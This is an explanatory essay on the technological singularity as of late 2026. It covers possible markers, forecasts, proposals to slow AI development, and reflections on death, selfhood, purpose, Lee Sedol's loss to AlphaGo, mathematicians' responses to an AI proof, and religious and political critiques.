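The first marker is the closest to Good's idea. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said on 30 November that models can't yet build their successors without human help but might be able to "in the near future" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). A company could test this by having its researchers stop work for three months and seeing whether its models kept improving. Even so, if people's share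 of the work fell from a half to a tenth and then to a hundredth, there might be no particular day on which they stopped mattering.

Economic growth is easier to measure, but it may not reflect the change. Altman expects AI to make things so cheap that GDP may fall while life gets much better. GDP counts what people pay for, so a free cure for the common cold would lower it by what people now spend on cold remedies. Sullivan made a similar point in 1998, when he imagined humans dissolving into a "soup of thinking abilities" while an economist recorded a modest rise in national income. So although a doubling of the economy in four years would be strong evidence of an extraordinary change, ordinary growth is weaker evidence against one.

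The third marker depends on how long the confusion lasts. Nobody yet understands the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians expect to. A better sign of a singularity would be a growing delay between a machine's result and a good human explanation, from months to years to decades. Mathematicians have had such results for less than a year, too short a time to show a trend.

Altman said in December that it would be hard to find an expert in AI or mathematics who had predicted in January what models would achieve by the end of the year. Experts' failure to predict progress is the marker closest to Vinge's original idea, though experts have also failed to foresee inventions that involved no superhuman mind.

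### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts of machine intelligence have been both too early and too late. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, while Aaronson guessed in 2008 that even human-level AI was many centuries away.

Some people at AI companies expect major steps within a few years. In May 2026, Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That would nearly meet the first marker, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, since each successor could be only slightly better than the last.

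Altman is less willing to name a date. Sanders reports that Altman could not make a confident prediction about 2029, and that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close because computing power and energy are limited and the real world is complex. In the transcript from 凤凰网, Altman also says that OpenAI's intuitions about what its newest models can do are often wrong. A year earlier, he would have said that no computer could prove a code safe against every possible calculation, but now he doesn't know.

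Other people have named a warning sign instead of a date. Bauschard cites Yudkowsky's remark that, for decades, solving the Riemann hypothesis was the sign of dangerously capable AI that people most often named in advance. Naming a sign in advance keeps people from adjusting it to fit events. But the people who chose this one could not know what else AI would be able to do when it solved the problem, and in November 2026 AI still needed people to direct its development.

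### Proposals to slow down

Some AI leaders want to slow the change, whenever it comes. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November he proposed a law requiring developers to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

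A wait would have little effect while each round of improvement takes months, and a large one if AI made the rounds short. The table shows how many rounds would fit into a year, on the simplifying assumption that no progress happens during the wait:

| Research time per round | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
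| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A company could keep using its older models during the wait, so progress would continue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic's own rule lets staff use the new model for safety and security work from the start.

The wait limits how often a new model can improve its successor, but not how much better the successor is. Altman's proposal addresses the size of the improvement. On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week later, Altman said the purpose was to ensure that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future", and that things we can't understand may be harder to control. He doesn't want the limit to be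 permanent. He expects people to become more capable, because machines will explain things better and because biology or brain implants may improve our minds.

To enforce the limit, governments would need to measure how far AI exceeds people. Altman said OpenAI had begun to share its models' perplexity to show how quickly they are improving. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so a lower figure means better prediction. It doesn't measure whether people can follow the model's reasoning. Today's models still fail at some things most people find easy, yet one has already produced a proof that nobody understands. A limit high enough to let AI cure diseases might therefore also allow cures that people can't understand.

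Many critics distrust the people making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster by racing to superintelligence, and that even its best safety practices are inadequate. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) remarked that Altman runs one of the companies that could slow down. Anthropic chose 14 days, less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei recommended for everyone. That choice supports the view that companies won't slow down enough on their own, and so also supports the law he wants.

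When Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused the company of warning of disaster and then racing ahead (Outlook Business). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Musk would never agree to one. Musk did respond favourably to Amodei's September essay, but that response did not commit him to anything.

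China is a harder problem. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait set American companies back 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait, two to four waits would use up the lead. This is one reason Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause. He wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict exports of the technology China needs to catch up.

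People also die when cures are delayed. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Under the proposed wait, a new model could work on medicine from its first day, but its better successor would arrive later, and so would any cures that only the successor could find.

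## What the singularity is said to change about human existence

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil writes that the singularity will change the ideas in which people find meaning, including their ideas about business and about death. He calls this future neither utopian nor dystopian, and admits that he isn't entirely comfortable with all of its consequences.

Kurzweil's claims about death and Vinge's about the self depend on technology that would alter human bodies and minds. But the arrival of superior machines might force people to rethink their place in the world even without such changes.

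### Death

Kurzweil predicts that people will be able to live as long as they want, which he calls "subtly different" from living for ever. If medicine ended ageing and disease but everyone still had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, half would die within about 1,400 years, and only one in 150 would live to 10,000. People would die by accident or by choice, with no natural limit to their lifespan.

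That would upset many ordinary plans. People choose careers at twenty and have children before forty because they have a limited number of years. But death would matter at least as much as it does now. A fatal car crash at thirty now takes about fifty years of life from a person. In this example it would take two thousand on average, so people might think hard before getting into a car.

In the 1993 essay, Vinge raised a different difficulty, that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To go on living it would have to grow, and once it had grown enough it might feel little kinship with the person it used to be. The philosopher Bernard Williams had described a similar dilemma in 1973, using a character from a Czech play who has been 42 for three hundred years and is bored with everything. If her character stays the same,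 she runs out of things to want, but if it changes enough to give her new wants, it is unclear why her present self should look forward to that future.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. A finite brain that lived forever would eventually repeat itself exactly, but it has so many possible states that a few thousand years would not come close to exhausting them. People also forget, so someone who clearly remembered only her last hundred years could learn the cello every few centuries and enjoy it each time. Her life would look like Vinge's tape loop to an observer who remembered all of it.

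The second half is harder to answer, though ordinary lives contain a mild version of it. A woman of eighty may share very few opinions, tastes or memories with the child she was at five, yet hardly anyone concludes that the child would have been better off dying. Vinge's immortal would change far more, but he gives no reason to think that the original person disappears at a particular point.

### The self

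Vinge worried less about humans losing their leading place than about the singularity contradicting "some of our most deeply held notions of being", above all the idea that each person is one separate, lasting self. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy themselves, merge, and grow or shrink to fit the problem they were working on.

Suppose a woman takes out a loan on Monday and then copies her mind. Both copies remember promising to repay it. On Wednesday one of them steals a car, and on Friday they merge into one mind that remembers both versions of the week. It isn't obvious which copy owed the money on Thursday, or whether the merged woman deserves punishment for a theft that one of her predecessors knew nothing about. It is also unclear how many votes she had while both copies existed.

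Laws about debt, guilt and voting all assume that a person stays one person. Vinge thought our ideas of good and evil rest on the same assumption, since they grew up among minds that couldn't merge and could exchange only a little information through speech and writing. The new world, he wrote, would be too different to fit them, however kindly people brought it about. He saw only "glimmerings" of an ethics that might replace them. One possibility was to tell self from other by how much information passes between two minds. Another was a rule he attributed to Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. (Vinge could not find where Good had said this.)

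A technology for copying minds would turn old arguments about the self into practical problems for courts and families. Buddhist philosophers have denied for more than two thousand years that there is a lasting self, and David Hume found only a stream of perceptions when he looked for his own. In 1984 Derek Parfit used imaginary cases in which people are copied or divided to argue that survival can be a matter of degree, and he found the conclusion consoling. Anyone convinced by these arguments can stop believing in a lasting self without waiting for the technology.

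The technology is also far off. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map alone is not enough to run a mind.

### A world that needs nothing from people

Bostrom wrote his 2014 book about what might happen if AI went wrong. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that everything goes right. People build superintelligence safely, use it well, and no longer need human effort for any practical purpose. He calls this condition "post-instrumental". He also supposes that people could change their own nature in almost any way they liked.

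Most earlier utopias were much less extreme. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls them "shallow" because they still have problems, which their people handle better than we do. A society with free, excellent health care still needs nurses if people fall ill, and those nurses can easily say what their purpose is.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, and people fill their time as the retired and the rich do now. He thinks societies could adapt to that by developing a culture of leisure. In deep redundancy, leisure activities lose their practical purpose too. For example, a retired man may run every morning to protect his heart. If tiny robots in his blood kept him perfectly fit, he would have no reason to run except for its own sake.

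Some of the remedies Bostrom considers are familiar from sport. A climber who could take a helicopter to the summit chooses to walk, because her goal is to get there by her own effort. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists others, including honouring the traditions of one's elders and receiving a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs something from you in particular. If a friend asks you to sing at her wedding, for example, a machine with a better voice can't take your place, because she wants you to be the one singing.

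The wedding singer is a better answer than the mountain climber, because she lets somebody down if she stays at home, while nobody suffers if the climber drops her goal. But a wedding song is a small thing compared with what people now do for one another, so a surgeon who retires to sing at weddings might reasonably feel that she used to matter more.

Bostrom also assumes that people can rewrite their natures, so the surgeon could remove her wish to be needed. She would then feel perfectly content, but if being needed was good for her in itself, she would only have stopped noticing her problem, not solved it. Arena Magazine objects that Bostrom imagines recognisably human people in a world where hardly anyone would choose to stay that way. Other reviewers complained that he doesn't answer his main question. One whom Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* says that the book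 surveys possible answers and then runs out of time on page 427.

### Surpassed, unneeded or told

People who kept their present bodies and brains might still have to rethink their place in the world, for any of three reasons:

- Machines are cleverer than they are.
- Nobody needs what they do.
- A superior mind tells them something about existence that they have no way to evaluate.

Being surpassed by machines and being made unnecessary by them can happen separately. Computers surpassed the best chess players decades ago, yet chess professionals still have careers because audiences want to watch people play. In the early nineteenth century, power looms made handloom weavers unnecessary, though the looms had no intelligence.

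To see what the third would involve, suppose a dying man can have his brain scanned and copied into a machine. He asks a superintelligence whether the copy will be him, and it says yes, for reasons he can't follow. Trying it wouldn't settle the question, since the copy would remember his life and report that the procedure had worked whether or not he had survived it. He would have to stake his life on an answer he couldn't check before or afterwards. People have accepted answers about death from priests and scriptures for thousands of years, but this adviser might already have been right about everything he could check.

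Writers usually compare humanity's loss of first place in intelligence to the changes brought by Copernicus, who moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin, who made humans one more product of natural selection. In 1917 Sigmund Freud counted both as blows to humanity's self-love and added his own theory of the unconscious as a third. Antikythera, a research programme on the philosophy of computation, similarly compares computers to the telescope, which brought about "Copernican shifts in self-comprehension".

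The comparison is encouraging in one respect, because schoolchildren now learn that the Earth goes round the sun without feeling demoted. It is even doubtful that Copernicus demoted anyone, since in medieval cosmology the centre was the lowest place in the universe, and Dante put Satan there. The historian Dennis Danielson has argued that the story of a humiliating fall from the centre is a later invention. Losing a position hurts less if people didn't value it, and people who grow up with superhuman machines may never think of cleverness as what makes humans matter.

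But the comparison fails in other ways. Copernicus and Darwin changed what people believed about themselves without taking away their work. People also made those discoveries themselves and could follow the reasoning. Anyone with a small telescope could see moons circling Jupiter, and Darwin wrote for ordinary educated readers. If a machine finds the next great truth about humanity, people may not have the consolation of having discovered it themselves. And the Earth was already moving before Copernicus, whereas people would have to build superintelligence, so they can still argue about whether to do it.

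The economist Glen Weyl told an audience in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in collective form, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). No individual could run a city's food supply, for example, and people have long lived with this without feeling humiliated. But the system that supplies a city's food consists largely of people, each with something to do. Weyl's point makes being surpassed easier to accept, but it is little comfort to people who aren't needed.

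### What Lee Sedol lost

In 2016 a machine, AlphaGo, beat the Go player Lee Sedol four games to one. He retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player there was "an entity that cannot be defeated", as Courthouse News reported at the time. In The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he recalled that "my entire world was collapsing" and that he could no longer enjoy the game.

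He later gave a more specific explanation than the pain of coming second. In August 2026 he told the reporter 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, that he had learned Go as an art that should have no correct answers, and that after AlphaGo players studied from what amounted to an answer sheet. He had hoped to show other players where the game could go next, but nobody needed him to once professionals were all trying to understand and catch up with the machines, and the profession lost its meaning for him. Laughing, he described himself as the first person to lose a job to AI.

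For Lee Sedol, not being able to understand the machines was a separate loss. The version of AlphaGo that appeared in early 2017 amazed him, but he told Jo (2026), in *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*, that its successor could no longer amaze him because he couldn't tell what its moves were for.

Other players responded differently to the defeat. Lee's older brother, also a professional, was shocked by the result but was still playing in 2024 and training with AI. In September 2026 the Korean newspaper Financial News reported that Lee himself thinks players understand the machines much better after years of studying them, and have begun to play a human kind of Go again. He thought a player who understood even three in ten of an AI's moves could be among the best in the world. He also said the gap between himself and today's top player, Shin Jin-seo, was like that between heaven and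 earth.

Lee says he would "of course" play AlphaGo again, and that it was an honour to be the first. He has since written books, designed board games and taught at a university, and he told 연 that he is still looking for the main thing to do with his life.

### Mathematicians in autumn 2026

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), by the mathematician Kit Yates, suggests that mathematics may have had its own "Move 37", the move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that human experts at first took for a mistake. Other mathematicians had by then been writing about their feelings for weeks. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed responses from mathematicians in the days after OpenAI's October release.

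Some mathematicians were astonished. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found it, along with two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. He concluded that mathematicians shouldn't retreat to whatever still looks human in their work, because their role would then keep shrinking.

Others worried that no one would need them. Henry Bradford feared that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Nicholas Williams thought the goal must always be human understanding, but he was sad for people who like to solve problems. Henry Wilton saw open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, and that was valuable because mathematicians valued it. He compared the release of so many solutions at once to a tsunami.

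In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), written a few days before the release, Buzzard sorted his colleagues' reactions into the stages of grief. A doctoral student had watched ChatGPT prove, on its first attempt, a lemma the student was stuck on, and wondered what the point of it all was. A postdoctoral researcher was thinking of leaving. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said he would not use AI and would "die on that hill". Buzzard himself wakes up every morning excited about the future of the field.

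Scholze also described receiving a result without an explanation. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how many independent solutions in fractions its equation has. When two mathematicians found a curve of rank 29, they could explain geometrically where it came from. The new curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only their equations. "We didn't *learn* anything really", he said. Christina Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, makes a similar complaint about the Riemann proof, which probably contains new links between branches of mathematics that nobody can yet find.

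The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, compares the mathematicians' distress with what readers lost when they stopped going to libraries. Someone looking for one book used to come across a better one on the next shelf. Gans valued those discoveries, as other readers did, but he hasn't been inside a library for decades. The comparison suggests that students who never had some of what mathematicians now mourn may not miss it. It doesn't show that the loss is unimportant, since people can lose something valuable and forget they had it.

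### How far these reactions generalise

People with strong feelings were more likely to write to Proofs and Prompts. Mathematicians and Go champions have also built their lives around being unusually clever. A gardener or a bus driver may care much less that a machine can prove theorems and more about whether it can do their job.

Two surveys from 2025 reached more people, but they collected forecasts, mostly about other people, and don't show how anyone feels after a machine has surpassed them. In June, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults. Half expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make them better. For creative thinking, 53% expected AI to make people worse and 16% expected it to make them better. Elon University's *Being Human in 2035* gathered the views of 301 technology experts, who were not a random sample. More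 of them expected AI to harm people's sense of identity, meaning and purpose than to strengthen it.

Even the best evidence comes from early stages of the change. Lee lost his place in one game but could still look for another place elsewhere. Nobody has been in the situation Bostrom asks about, in which people have nowhere else to look.

### A religious story

In 2008 Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He borrowed a joke from the novelist Ken MacLeod, who had named it the Rapture for nerds, after the moment when, some Christians believe, Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci turned the joke into a detailed argument. In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, he compares writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil with the authors of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, and finds the same story in both:

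| Part of the story | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the present | Evil powers rule the world | Bodies are frail and brains are slow |
| What guarantees the change | God | Evolution and accelerating technology |
| The world to come | A heavenly kingdom | A universe full of intelligence |
| How people will live in it | In new, incorruptible bodies | In machines or as software |

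In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil complains that much human thought is "derivative, petty, and circumscribed", and he calls the last stage of history "The Universe Wakes Up". He says that truly understanding the singularity changes one's view of life, and he calls someone who has thought through what it means for their own life a singularitarian. Vinge ends his essay by endorsing the physicist Freeman Dyson's definition of God as what mind becomes when it has "passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, one contributor compares the merging of minds to the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin's hope that humanity would unite into a single, almost godlike being.

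Geraci also thinks the story helps the people who tell it, because it brings prestige and money to research on AI and robots.

Critics can test part of this explanation. If people believe in the singularity because they are afraid to die, they should tend to predict that it will come just in time to save them. Kurzweil's date of 2045 looks suspicious, since he would be 97 then. But in 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found no such tendency. More than a third of the forecasts put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever the forecaster's age. This clustering is a reason to distrust the dates, but fear of death doesn't explain it.

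In his Machine Intelligence Research Institute post on the three schools, Yudkowsky complained that people who dismiss the singularity as "geek religion" have not engaged with any of the three. His complaint is fair, because an idea's resemblance to religion has no bearing on whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea because it sounded like Genesis, but later observations supported a hot, dense beginning. Likewise, whether r is above 1 depends on how hard it is to improve software, however much the singularity sounds like the Book of Revelation.

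Geraci's comparison can still help readers see where to be careful. People find it easy to believe that they and those they love won't have to die, so they should ask for better evidence of that than of a claim they have no wish to believe. Kurzweil's argument from the growth of computing power per dollar has held up very well, and nothing in the ancient apocalypses corresponds to it. But he has almost no data for the parts of his case that most resemble religion, such as new bodies and an awakened universe.

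### What religious writers say

Religious writers mostly don't welcome the resemblance. The Vatican's January 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* warned that replacing God with a human artefact is idolatry, and that people who did so would really be worshipping themselves.

In *The Singularity Is a Mirror*, published in a journal that opposes abortion and euthanasia, Jason Morgan (2025) accepts that computers will keep getting faster and cleverer but denies that people can merge with them. He thinks Kurzweil, who treats the mind as information, confuses the brain with the mind and soul, which Morgan says are not made of matter. He argues that computers only process information and that only minds understand what it means. His example is CAPTCHAs, the blurry picture puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Programs now solve many of these puzzles, but his main claim doesn't depend on the example,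 since a machine might solve them all and still have no soul.

If Morgan is right, the dying man should refuse the scan, because the copy won't be him. But a machine without a soul could still outthink people and take their jobs. Morgan's objection therefore counts against Kurzweil's hopes about death, but not against the other reasons for reassessment.

*The Singularity Has Arrived* (2026), by Adrian Drayton in *Insights*, a magazine of the Uniting Church in Australia, responds to Altman's July statement. Drayton thinks it matters less whether Altman is right than whether AI helps people become "more fully human", protects the vulnerable and shares opportunity fairly. He wants theologians, nurses and ordinary citizens, as well as engineers, to help decide, and concludes that the harder task is "becoming wiser people".

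### A political story

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in December 2025, James O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence gives power to the people who build AI. He says that Sam Altman and Elon Musk warn about the danger while racing to create it. If only a few experts can save humanity from its own invention, he argues, those experts seem to deserve vast amounts of money and little interference. He also writes that executives who call progress unstoppable mean that nobody can stop them.

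He thinks the story also hides harm that AI does now. Warehouse software directs workers' movements and records how long they spend in the bathroom. Moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to recognise them. A law could help these people this year, but he argues that governments are harder to interest in one once they believe the same technology may soon end all work, or all life.

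His most interesting claim is that the prophecy can help to fulfil itself. Investors fund superintelligence because they expect it, and researchers go where the money is, which leaves other kinds of AI without money or researchers.

Some of the essay's arguments are weaker. O'Sullivan says that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. That record is a good reason to doubt a predicted date, but it can't show that progress is slow now, and AI advanced much faster in 2026 than his essay suggests it would. His account of motives is also hard to test. On his account, executives who call for faster progress want profit, and executives who ask for laws to slow themselves down, as Amodei has since done, are posing as humanity's guardians. Both may be true, but a theory that fits either behaviour gets little support from either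 one. Efforts to address present and future harms also don't always compete, since a government can protect warehouse workers and inspect AI laboratories in the same year.

O'Sullivan says his argument is about who decides what to build, not whether superintelligence will arrive, and it holds even if every forecast in Kurzweil's books comes true. It also applies to the question of purpose. Bostrom begins with a world in which nobody needs human effort, but people would have to make many separate decisions before that world could exist. One would be the choice that Park fears, to stop training mathematicians because machines can prove theorems. A university with the same machines could instead decide that it needs more people who understand proofs.
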